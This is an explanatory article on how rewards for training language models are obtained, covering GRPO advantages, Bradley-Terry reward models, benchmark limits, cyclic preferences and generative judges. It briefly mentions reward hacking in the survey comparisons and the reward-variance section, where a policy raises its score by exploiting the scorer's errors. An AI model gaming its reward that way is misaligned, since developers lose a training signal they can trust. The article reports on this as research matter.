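# Model-based and model-free rewards for language models: learned scorers, rules and references

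## What the reward does in training, and the two ways to obtain it

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from the text before it. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text. At that stage it can continue a passage, but it may follow a question such as "What is the capital of France?" with more questions like it. Further training, called post-training, turns the network into an assistant or a problem solver. In reinforcement learning, one method of post-training, the model writes responses to prompts, each response receives a score, and an algorithm changes the network's weights to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

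That score is the reward, and there are two broad ways to get it. A model-based reward comes from a second language model that judges responses, usually after developers have fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller, specialised dataset) to do so. A model-free reward needs no learned scorer. A program might compare the final answer with a known one, run the model's code against a set of tests, or measure how closely the response matches a reference text. InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model whose training method many later assistants followed, learned from a model-based reward. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025, learned to solve reasoning problems from rule-based checks, and its final round of training added reward models for general preferences.

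### From a prompt to a change in the weights

One turn of the training loop goes like this:

1. The training program draws a prompt from a dataset, say a school mathematics problem.
2. The policy, which is the name for the model in training, writes a response. It picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the same prompt gives different responses on different tries.
3. A scorer takes the prompt and the response and returns one number.
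4. The algorithm adjusts the policy's weights a little, and the loop starts again.

The RLHF Book, an online textbook on this kind of training, writes the fourth step roughly as follows:

change in weights ∝ Ψ × ∇ log π(token | text so far)

Here π is the probability that the policy gives to a token, and ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to make that token more likely. Ψ measures how good the outcome was. The update makes the token more likely if Ψ is positive and less likely if Ψ is negative.

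The algorithms need a single number because Ψ multiplies a direction. Someone must first reduce a paragraph of criticism, or a list of separate grades for accuracy and tone, to a scalar, which means deciding how much a point of tone is worth against a point of accuracy. Rewards that look purely objective involve the same choice. As *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out, checking a mathematical answer against a known solution shows whether it is correct but doesn't determine what to reward or by how much, and developers may also want to reward style, consistency or length.

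In this formula, the gradient runs through the policy's probabilities but not through the scorer, so the algorithm needs only the reward's value, not how the scorer computed it. The scorer can therefore be a compiler or a neural network, and developers can swap one kind of reward for the other without changing the rest of the training loop. This is what makes the two kinds comparable.

### Turning rewards into advantages

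The raw reward is a poor choice for Ψ. If a scorer gives every response between 5 and 8, the update reinforces all of them, including the bad ones. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the policy's usual score on that prompt, and use the difference, called the advantage, as Ψ.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which has become a popular choice for reasoning tasks, gets its baseline by having the policy answer the same prompt several times (64 times in that paper). With G responses and rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is

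Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. When the scorer gives one reward per response, every token in the response receives the same Aᵢ.

Suppose the policy answers a problem four times and gets it right twice, for rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update makes the two correct responses more likely and the two wrong ones less likely, weighting all four equally. Now suppose a reward model scores four responses at 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.5. The mean is again 0.5, the standard deviation is about 1.27, and the advantages are +1.18, +0.39, 0 and −1.57. The third response's score equals the mean, so it has no effect on the policy's weights.

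| Rewards of four responses | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 2.0, 1.0, 0.5, −1.5 | 0.5 | 1.27 | +1.18, +0.39, 0, −1.57 |
| 0.51, 0.50, 0.50, 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.007 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

Adding ten points to every score in a group, or doubling them all, leaves the advantages unchanged. This suits learned scorers because, as *DeepSeekMath* notes, they are usually trained on comparisons between responses to the same question, so only the differences between their scores are meaningful.

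The kind of reward starts to matter in the last two rows of the table. A learned scorer almost never gives four responses exactly the same score. When the responses are about equally good, dividing by the standard deviation inflates a gap of one hundredth of a point into an advantage larger than the one that separated right from wrong in the first row. Some of that gap will be noise in the scorer. A checker that returns only 0 or 1 doesn't have this problem, but on a hard prompt it often returns 0 for all four responses, so the policy learns nothing from the group.

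The *RLHF Book* describes a related bias. When the policy nearly always solves a prompt, or nearly always fails it, the rewards have a small standard deviation, and dividing by it makes the advantages larger. One variant of GRPO skips the division for that reason. However, this gives less weight to prompts on which only one or two attempts succeed, and those may be the most instructive.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies. PPO trains an extra network to predict the reward to come at each token and uses that prediction as its baseline. It also stops pushing a token's probability once that probability has moved in the intended direction by more than a set fraction of its value when the policy generated the response. GRPO keeps this limit but drops the extra network.

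Developers can add a KL penalty to either algorithm. It lowers the training objective in proportion to how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of the reference model, a frozen earlier copy of the policy. The penalty is partly meant to keep the policy's responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. This matters less when a program checks the answer, and many recipes for reasoning models now turn the penalty off, according to the *RLHF Book*.

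### Where the surveys draw the line

Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey that appeared at a conference in November 2025 under the title *A Comprehensive Survey on Learning from Rewards for Large Language Models*, draws the distinction by asking whether anyone has trained a dedicated reward model. Model-based rewards come from such a model, and Wu lists three designs:

- A scalar reward model outputs a score and typically learns from preference pairs (two responses to one prompt, with a label for the better one) through the Bradley-Terry loss, which widens the gap between the two scores.
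- A generative reward model writes a critique.
- A semi-scalar model does both, usually with two output layers.

Model-free rewards come directly from preference data, tools or stored knowledge.

Wu also claims that there is a trade-off between the two. Model-based rewards are flexible, they generalise, and developers can reuse a trained scorer across tasks. But they need costly preference data, they overfit, and they may introduce bias or reward hacking (the policy raising its reward by exploiting errors in the scorer instead of doing the task better). Model-free rewards make for a simpler pipeline that learns from fewer samples and is "usually more stable", but each one tends to serve a single task. Wu cites no experiments for these claims in the passage making the comparison, so they are best read as hypotheses.

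Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, divide rewards into model-based, rule-based and self-reward. Rule-based rewards come from hand-written checks of the answer or its format, which are the basis of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In self-reward, the policy supplies its own feedback, for instance from its confidence in an answer or from a vote among its own attempts. They rate the risk of reward hacking as medium for model-based rewards, low for rule-based rewards and high for self-reward, and annotation cost as high for model-based rewards and low for the other two.

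The two surveys roughly agree on cost and generality but disagree on stability. Wu expects model-free training to be more stable, while Pan and colleagues report that all-or-nothing rewards destabilise training, especially early on, when the policy rarely gets anything fully right. The row of four zeros in the table shows one way this can happen. Both views could hold at different difficulties, since a checker gives a clean signal on problems that the policy solves about half the time and hardly any signal on problems that it almost never solves. Pan and colleagues base their ratings on judgement, not measurement, and call conclusions from the many unreviewed papers in their corpus preliminary.

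Both surveys also present GRPO as a method that does without a reward model, but *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced it, trained a reward model from a 7-billion-parameter language model and used it to score every response. GRPO removed the extra network that PPO uses for the baseline. The reward model's labels came from checking final answers, so it was a learned approximation of a rule. GRPO works with either kind of reward, so a developer's use of it doesn't show which kind they chose.

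*DeepSeekMath* has an early version of this distinction in a table that marks the reward in each training method as "Rule" or "Model". In its experiments, GRPO with the reward model beat a simpler method that fine-tuned the policy on its own correct answers. But the simpler method reinforced every correct answer equally and never penalised a wrong one. Because the algorithm changed along with the reward, the result isn't evidence for learned scorers over rules.

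Other surveys classify rewards differently. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) focuses on rewards with learned parameters and sorts them into discriminative (a network that outputs a score), generative and implicit types. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) covers more than language models and sorts rewards by source (a human or an AI system), by mechanism (a reward for the task itself or for something like curiosity) and by what the reward is learned from (demonstrations, goals or preferences).

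Yu and colleagues' definitions also help distinguish two meanings of "model-based" and "model-free". In classical reinforcement learning, a task has a transition function, which gives the next state of the world after an action, and a separate reward function. "Model-free" there means that the agent learns without a model of the transitions, regardless of how the reward is computed. PPO and GRPO are therefore model-free in the classical sense even when a large reward model scores the responses. The question of whether to model transitions hardly arises for a language model that writes a single response, because the next state is the text so far plus one more token.

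### Where human preference enters

Every reward contains somebody's view of what a good response is, and the kinds differ in the point at which that view gets in.

A trained scorer learns what to reward from labels. For InstructGPT, annotators ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The scorer was trained on those pairs and then extrapolated to responses that nobody had compared. Labels can also come from AI models. Zhong and colleagues trace this practice to a 2022 system whose scorer learned helpfulness from human comparisons and harmlessness from a language model's comparisons.

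With a rule, a person writes down the preference. DeepSeek-R1's reward had an accuracy part, which depended on a correct final answer in a set format (inside a box, for instance), and a format part, which depended on the model putting its reasoning between two tags. Anyone can read such a rule and object to it, but the rule doesn't account for anything its writer didn't foresee. *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) lists false negatives, which are correct responses that go unrewarded, among the known faults of such rules.

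A preference can also be recorded as a stored answer. Someone picks or writes an answer they consider good, and the reward measures how close the policy's response is to it. Developers can also train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a scorer. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO, 2023) uses each preference pair in the policy's training objective, which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

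Rubrics, written lists of criteria for grading a response, mix these routes. Experts may write the criteria, or developers may derive them from pairwise comparisons, as in work cited by *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026). A language model then judges the response on each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts into one number.

### Cases that fit neither label cleanly

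| Case | Where the sources put it | Why the label is in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Model-free for Wu. Its implicit reward is model-based for Pan and colleagues and a type of its own for Zhong and colleagues. *DeepSeekMath* marks it "Rule". | No separate scorer runs, yet the policy's probabilities, set against the reference model's, amount to a reward for every response. |
| A general language model that developers prompt to judge, with no fine-tuning | Model-based for Wu, generative for Zhong and colleagues | Nobody trained a reward model, which Wu's own definition requires, but a learned network still produces the score. |
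| A rubric that a language model grades | A third approach beside human feedback and verifiable rewards in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* | The criteria are explicit, like a rule. The verdict on each one is a model's, and the reward is only as good as that model. |
| The policy's own probabilities | Mostly self-reward for Pan and colleagues | A learned network produces the number, but it is the network in training and not a separate judge. |

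A workable test is whether a separate language model has to judge each response to produce the reward. By this test, the prompted judge and the rubric grader are model-based. That seems right, since a policy can drift towards responses that a judge overrates even if nobody fine-tuned the judge. DPO and the policy's own probabilities are model-free, although both depend on what a network has learned. DPO's reference model supplies probabilities but doesn't judge responses.

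The same method can fall into different categories even within one survey. Dense-Path REINFORCE rewards each token by the difference between two models' log-probabilities for it. Pan and colleagues discuss it in their chapter on model-based rewards but list it in their summary table as a representative of self-reward.

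## Scalar reward models: a language model with a scoring head

A scalar reward model is an ordinary language model with a different last layer. A language model's last layer turns the network's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000, and the model uses those scores to pick its next token. To build a reward model, developers replace that layer with one that outputs a single number, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes. *Open Rubric System* (2026) still calls this design the standard source of rewards in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a policy on rewards learned from people's preferences.

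### From a text to a score

1. The prompt and the response enter the network as one sequence of tokens, in the model's usual chat format.
2. The network, a transformer (the design behind almost all current language models), computes a hidden state for each token. A hidden state is a list of several thousand numbers.
3. The scoring head takes the hidden state h of the last token and multiplies it by a learned vector w of the same length. The result, r = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …, is the reward.

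The head uses the last token because each hidden state in this type of network depends only on the tokens up to that point, so only the last one reflects the whole response. The last token is often a special end-of-sequence token, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book, 2025). The scorer computes the score in one pass through the network, without generating text, and the same text gets the same score every time.

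The vector w has a few thousand entries, while the layers beneath it have billions of weights. Most of the computation that determines the score happens in those layers, and developers usually train them along with the head. *AdaJudge* (2026) describes an exception, an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers trained only the head, and calls the approach "simple but competitive".

### The Bradley-Terry loss

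Annotators only indicate which of two responses is better, so training needs a link between scores and choices. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect those strengths with some noise. For two responses to the same prompt with scores r₁ and r₂,

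P(response 1 preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The loss for a labelled pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice:

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

Suppose the model scores the preferred response at 1.2 and the other at 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the model assigns the annotator's choice a probability of 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If the annotator had chosen the other response, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17.

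| Score of preferred response | Score of rejected response | Probability of the label | Loss | Weight of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.31 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| 11.2 | 10.4 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 4.4 | 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The last column is one minus the probability, which determines how strongly the pair pushes the two scores apart. The updates are largest when the model ranks the pair the wrong way round, as in the second row. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* instead describes a built-in focus on hard examples, with the largest updates for pairs whose scores are close. Some wrong rankings are the model's mistakes and some are the annotator's, and the loss treats both alike. A confident model therefore gets its strongest corrections from mislabelled pairs, which is one reason to clean the data.

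The first and third rows have the same loss because only the gap between scores matters. Developers could add ten points to every score for one prompt and a different constant for the next without changing the loss, so training never fixes a zero point. If a poem scores 3 and an answer to a coding question scores 1, it doesn't follow that the poem is the better response to its prompt. The zero points are unlikely to be random, because the network shares its weights across prompts, but the loss doesn't correct them if they drift.

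Comparing scores is safe when the responses answer the same prompt. A gap of 0.8 between two such scores corresponds to odds of about 2.2 to 1 that the annotator prefers the higher-scoring response. GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean score, makes only comparisons of this kind. So does best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N responses and the scorer picks one. Discarding all training examples that score below 2, or subtracting a fixed penalty from a learned score, is riskier.

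### A documented recipe

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that Nvidia trained for the first of several rounds of reinforcement learning. Nvidia started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, added a linear predictor to its last hidden layer and minimised the Bradley-Terry loss on 82,000 preference pairs. Training used a batch size of 256, a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ and one epoch (one pass through the data), which comes to only about 320 updates of the weights.

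About 10,000 of the pairs came from HelpSteer2 and 36,000 from HelpSteer3, two public datasets with human labels. HelpSteer3's annotators rated each pair from −3 to 3 according to which response was better and by how much. The Nvidia team removed pairs rated 0. The loss they report uses only the direction of the remaining ratings, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one.

They generated the other pairs with two language models. The stronger model wrote the bad response and the weaker one wrote the good response, so that the reward model couldn't succeed just by recognising the better writer. They got the bad response from the stronger model by giving it a slightly off-topic rewrite of the prompt. Asking strong models to make subtle errors on purpose didn't work.

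The team chose among candidate models mainly with *RewardBench* (2024), a collection of chat, reasoning and safety prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. A model gets a pair right if it scores the chosen response higher, so random guessing would average 50%. Accuracy rose with size, from 92.0% for a 7-billion-parameter base model to 93.2% at 14 billion, 93.6% at 32 billion and 95.2% at 72 billion. The smaller models' scores depended more on a response's style than on its overall quality.

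The choice of base model also mattered, though the reasons are less clear. Qwen3-14B, a newer model that can reason at length before answering, scored 91.7% with its reasoning mode off but only 46.4%, worse than guessing, with it on. Wang and colleagues suspect that its developers optimised it more for mathematics and code than for general preferences.

Wang and colleagues got their best results from training for one epoch, which is the usual practice. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that a second epoch sometimes helped, as eight of their eighteen best combinations of base model and data used two. The best number of epochs probably depends on the dataset, so it is worth testing.

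### Cleaning 40 million pairs

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used far more data and much smaller models. They gathered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, kept 26 million, and trained eight models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with the plain Bradley-Terry loss.

The first of their two cleaning stages produced about a million pairs over eight rounds. Human annotators checked a core set under a strict protocol that required them to use a search engine for factual claims and have code run before judging it. In each round, the team trained a reward model, found the human-checked pairs it got wrong and searched the pool for similar ones. Language models then labelled these new pairs, guided by human-labelled examples in the prompt.

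No humans took part in the second stage, which covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs. Language models relabeled a pair only if its label disagreed with the best reward model so far. A second reward model, trained only on human-checked data, filtered the pairs further. This process could reinforce the first reward model's biases, since pairs that agree with that model are more likely to be kept. The human-checked data limits the problem but may not remove it.

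The table gives results on seven benchmarks and separately on one of them, RM-Bench, which varies the style of responses independently of their substance. The better response has the more polished style in RM-Bench's easy pairs, and the worse response does in its hard pairs.

| Model | Average, seven benchmarks | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 (first generation) | 71.2 | 88.9 | 42.1 |
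| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 73.8 | 92.1 | 54.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 75.2 | 93.0 | 59.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 79.3 | 91.9 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 85.8 | 97.0 | 86.5 |
| The same, plus relabelled discards | 88.6 | 97.6 | 93.5 |

The first-generation model did worse than chance on the hard pairs, so its scores depended more on style than on substance. The second-generation 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat a 70-billion-parameter predecessor by 12 points on average. The two second-generation 8-billion-parameter models had the same training data but scored differently, which again shows how much depends on the base model.

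Liu and colleagues also tested where the gains came from, using an early version of the data. Adding 12 million uncleaned pairs didn't improve their starting model, but about 290,000 cleaned pairs were enough to beat the best earlier open model. Cleaning by language models alone added 0.1 points. In a separate test of human labelling, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the reward model by 0.4 points, and annotators who followed the full protocol with its tools improved it by 3.2. For the last row of the table, they swapped the labels on pairs that the cleaning had rejected and trained on those too. The gain suggests that many public labels are reversed.

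These are still the strongest scalar models in comparisons from 2026. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports an average of 85.6 across three benchmarks for the 8-billion-parameter Llama version, compared with 78.1 and 74.0 for the other two scalar models it lists. *Patterning in Practice* (September 2026) puts the version with relabelled pairs at the top of its RM-Bench table. Such tables cover only published models, so a company's internal reward model could be better. *Skill-RM* also includes models that write out a judgement before scoring, which are the main rivals to this design.

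### Ratings, attributes and ensembles

Some developers change what the score means, for example by training on ratings. If annotators rate each response from 0 to 4, the loss can be the squared difference between the score r and the rating, (r − rating)². This fixes the zero point, because a response rated 4 should score 4 whatever the prompt. Scores are then comparable across prompts to the extent that annotators use the scale consistently.

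Ratings can also cover several attributes. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes ArmoRM, which predicts separate scores for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small gating network then uses the prompt to set each attribute's weight in the final score, which is the single scalar the policy receives. Correctness can therefore count for more in a physics question than in a poem, and developers can see which attribute produced a high score.

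A reward model can also predict a probability distribution over scores. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley-Terry model is a special case of this, in which the difference between two scores follows a logistic distribution with a scale of one.

Ensembles combine several reward models, for instance by averaging their scores or taking the lowest. Taking the lowest is meant to stop the policy from exploiting an error in any single model, but the result depends on each model's arbitrary zero point. If model A scores two responses at 2 and 0.5, and model B scores them at 1 and 3, the lowest scores are 1 and 0.5, so the first response wins. Adding five points to all of A's scores wouldn't change its training loss, but the lowest scores would become 1 and 3, and the second response would win. Averaging avoids this problem because adding five points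 to A's scores raises both averages equally.

So far the evidence for the more elaborate designs is weak. URM, which adds attribute scores and an estimate of uncertainty to an earlier Skywork model, scores 73.9 on RewardBench 2, compared with 73.1 for the Skywork model. Liu and colleagues compared several variants of their 27-billion-parameter Gemma model that used modified losses, and none had a higher average score than the original. They caution that this result covers only one series of models.

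### Why ranking accuracy is an incomplete test

These benchmarks all measure how often a reward model ranks responses correctly, but developers care about how good the policy becomes. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after training.

RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, has 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unreleased and taken from real conversations. The reward model usually has to pick one correct response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. The leading models on the first benchmark score at least 20 points lower on this one. One subset, called Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A model needs to score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should exceed the spread among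 the right answers. A reward model that scores "red" far above "green" would train the policy to always answer "red".

Malik and colleagues then found that benchmark scores predict how well a reward model performs in best-of-N sampling. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses on a range of tasks, and the results had a correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark scores.

In PPO training, by contrast, a higher benchmark score did not reliably produce a better policy. The team trained the same policy with 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training, and a version trained directly on the preference pairs with DPO averaged 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 brought the policy to roughly the DPO level. Some top-scoring reward models barely helped, and these had either started from a different base model than the policy or been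 trained on different prompts than the ones used in PPO.

The Nvidia recipe partly supports this. Wang and colleagues also found that a low RewardBench score usually predicted a poor policy, but that the reward model with the highest score didn't necessarily produce the best policy. They took their training prompts from the reward model's own dataset because unfamiliar prompts made training unstable. But they used a reward model based on Qwen2.5 to train policies based on Qwen3, and the policies improved on nearly every benchmark. So the reward model and policy don't always need the same base model, at least when the reward model is large and from a related family.

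*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the gap between accuracy and training results. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but the policy's progress also depends on reward variance, which is how widely the scores vary across the responses the policy is likely to write. A reward model can rank every response correctly and still give nearly the same score to all the likely ones, which leaves the policy with almost nothing to learn from.

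They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a set amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. For a simplified policy that stores a separate probability for each possible response, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow even when training with an almost completely inaccurate one is fast.

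To test this, they treated ArmoRM's scores as the true preferences and trained other reward models to imitate them. Some learned from pairs of responses written by the policy, and others from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' responses. They also built a reward model that ranked responses perfectly but compressed the scores. The table shows the two extremes of the trained models beside the two perfect rankers.

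| Source of the reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned only from the policy's own pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned only from UltraFeedback pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The reward model that ranked perfectly but had compressed scores improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training with an imperfect reward model could even raise the policy's ArmoRM score more than training with ArmoRM itself. After one epoch, true improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.40 with accuracy, and 0.94 with the average of the two. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers had designed to improve the policy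 slowly, so the negative correlation with accuracy may not hold in general.

The advantage of a less accurate model is also temporary, because with longer training true quality levels off sooner and can fall as the policy exploits the scorer's errors. Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also apply to GRPO, although they mainly used an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, as GRPO does. That division might help GRPO handle compressed scores, since it spreads them out again, but it also amplifies any noise.

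Their theory accounts for both of Malik and colleagues' results. In best-of-N sampling, only the order of the scores matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. In training, reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so the best reward model for one policy can be a poor one for another, and a single leaderboard can't rank reward models for every policy.

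### Preferences that run in a circle

There is a more basic objection to scalar rewards. The Bradley-Terry model assumes, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts it, that preferences are transitive: anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Groups of people can violate this even when each member is consistent. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with three people and three responses:

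| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | A | B |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | A | B | C |

Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these majority preferences, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A.

Training still produces scores, but Munos and colleagues prove that, whenever the Bradley-Terry model can't fit the preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on which responses went into the comparisons. In the example, if A, B and C appear equally often, all three get the same score. If people's preferences stay the same but B appears twice as often as each of the others, the best-fitting scores are about 0.17 for A, 0 for B and −0.17 for C. A scores highest because it beats B, which is now the most common opponent. The fitted model then gives A a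 58% chance of beating C, although two thirds of the people prefer C. If C were the most common response instead, B would score highest.

Munos and colleagues propose training a preference model, which takes two responses together and predicts which one people would choose. This model can represent a cycle of preferences. They then train the policy toward a Nash equilibrium, a mix of responses that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the example, the policy would give each of A, B and C a third of the time.

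A result in the same paper supports using scalar models in practice. With enough data, the fitted scores give each response the correct average win rate against the responses in the training comparisons, even if they get individual match-ups wrong. So if the comparisons use the current policy's own responses, a higher score means a better chance of beating what the policy typically writes now. That is enough to guide training, but only while the policy stays close to those responses, which is a reason to collect new pairs as the policy changes. Razin and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this. The reward model trained on the policy's own pairs had the highest variance and, among the trained reward models, the best accuracy on the policy's responses.

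How much cycles matter also depends on how common they are. Munos and colleagues construct their examples and don't measure how often cycles occur, and they note that researchers have long debated whether individuals' preferences are cyclic. The Skywork results suggest that bad labels have been a bigger obstacle than the Bradley-Terry formula. But benchmarks that mark one response as correct and the rest as wrong can hardly contain a cycle, so they wouldn't reveal a reward model's failure to represent cyclic preferences.

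## Generative reward models: turning a written judgement into a number

A generative reward model keeps the word-predicting output layer that a scalar reward model lacks. It reads a prompt with one or more responses and writes a judgement, such as "The score of this response is 3 out of 5", an example from Wu. People can read the judgement and dispute it. The model can also reason before it reaches a verdict, for instance by solving a mathematics problem before marking two solutions to it. GRPO and PPO still need one number per response, so developers have to convert the written judgement into a number. A judge that ranks responses well can give a poor training signal if developers convert its judgements badly.

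### Prompted judges and trained judges

The simplest judge is a general chat model with instructions and no further training. Developers give it the user's prompt and two responses, ask which response is better, and tell it to end its answer with the letter A or B.

The alternative is to fine-tune the judge on preference pairs, the same data that scalar models learn from. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, write the loss as

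loss = −log P(correct letter | instructions, prompt, response A, response B)

When the judge gives the letter A a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22 if the annotators preferred A and 1.61 if they preferred B. The Bradley-Terry loss has the same form, but a scalar model derives the probability from two scores that it computes separately. A generative judge reads both responses together and can compare them point by point, but its verdicts need not be consistent. It may prefer response X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, as a majority of voters can. Its verdict may also change when the two responses swap places, so developers usually randomise the order.

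This loss trains only the final letter. To train the reasoning before it, developers need examples of good judgements or a way to reward them. Two projects from 2025, RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM, used both.

### RM-R1: reasoning before the verdict

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, trained judges of 7 to 32 billion parameters in two stages. For judges that started from ordinary chat models, they first had stronger models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, explain why the preferred response was better in each of about 8,700 labelled pairs. They then trained the judge to imitate these explanations. In the second stage, they trained the judge on its own judgements with GRPO, using a reward of +1 if its verdict matched the label and −1 if it didn't. This reward is model-free, but developers can use the resulting judge as a model-based reward for a policy.

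The instructions tell the judge to sort each prompt into one of two types. If the prompt calls for reasoning, as in mathematics or coding, the judge solves the problem itself and then checks both responses against its solution. If the prompt is ordinary conversation, the judge writes a list of weighted criteria and compares the responses on each.

In one of the paper's examples, the judge compared responses to a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. It gave accuracy a weight of 40%, comprehensiveness 30%, clarity 20% and helpfulness 10%. It rejected the response with the longer list on the grounds that items such as "vision loss" are not typical of the disease. A version that had skipped the imitation stage preferred the longer list for its range. A readable judgement can still be wrong, since sickle-cell disease can damage the retina and causes vision loss in some patients.

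The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, a third benchmark of preference judgements.

| Model | Kind | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 92.5 | 70.1 | 69.3 | 77.5 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 95.1 | 70.9 | 70.5 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted judge | 86.7 | 72.5 | 73.8 | 77.7 |
| RM-R1, 7B (from Qwen-Instruct) | Reasoning judge | 85.2 | 70.2 | 66.4 | 73.9 |
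| RM-R1, 14B (from a reasoning model) | Reasoning judge | 88.9 | 81.5 | 68.5 | 79.6 |
| RM-R1, 32B (from a reasoning model) | Reasoning judge | 90.9 | 83.9 | 69.8 | 81.5 |

Nearly all of the judges' advantage comes from RM-Bench, where the largest judge reached 91.8% on mathematics and 74.1% on code, compared with previous bests of 73% and 63%. On RewardBench the scalar models scored higher, and the 7-billion-parameter judge did worse on average than a scalar model of about the same size.

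These models differ in their training data as well as their design. For a more controlled comparison, Chen and colleagues trained a version of their 32-billion-parameter judge, from the same base model and data, to give its verdict without reasoning. It averaged 77.4, compared with 81.2 for the version that reasons. The difference was only half a point on RewardBench but about seven on RMB. Reasoning therefore seems to help a large judge, but the Skywork-Reward-V2 results suggest that cleaner data can also improve a scalar model substantially.

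Reinforcement learning on the verdicts produced most of the training gain on RewardBench. The 32-billion-parameter base model scored 85.8 without any training as a judge, and this step raised its score to 89.5. Adding written criteria, prompt sorting and the imitation stage brought it to 91.4.

### Written scores, and sums of them

RM-R1 picks a winner, so its judgement doesn't measure how good a single response is. DeepSeek-GRM, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, scores each response instead. It is built on Gemma-2-27B, an open Google model. DeepSeek-GRM writes a few principles that suit the prompt, critiques the responses against them, and then gives each one a whole-number score from 1 to 10, which a program extracts from the text. The same format works for any number of responses.

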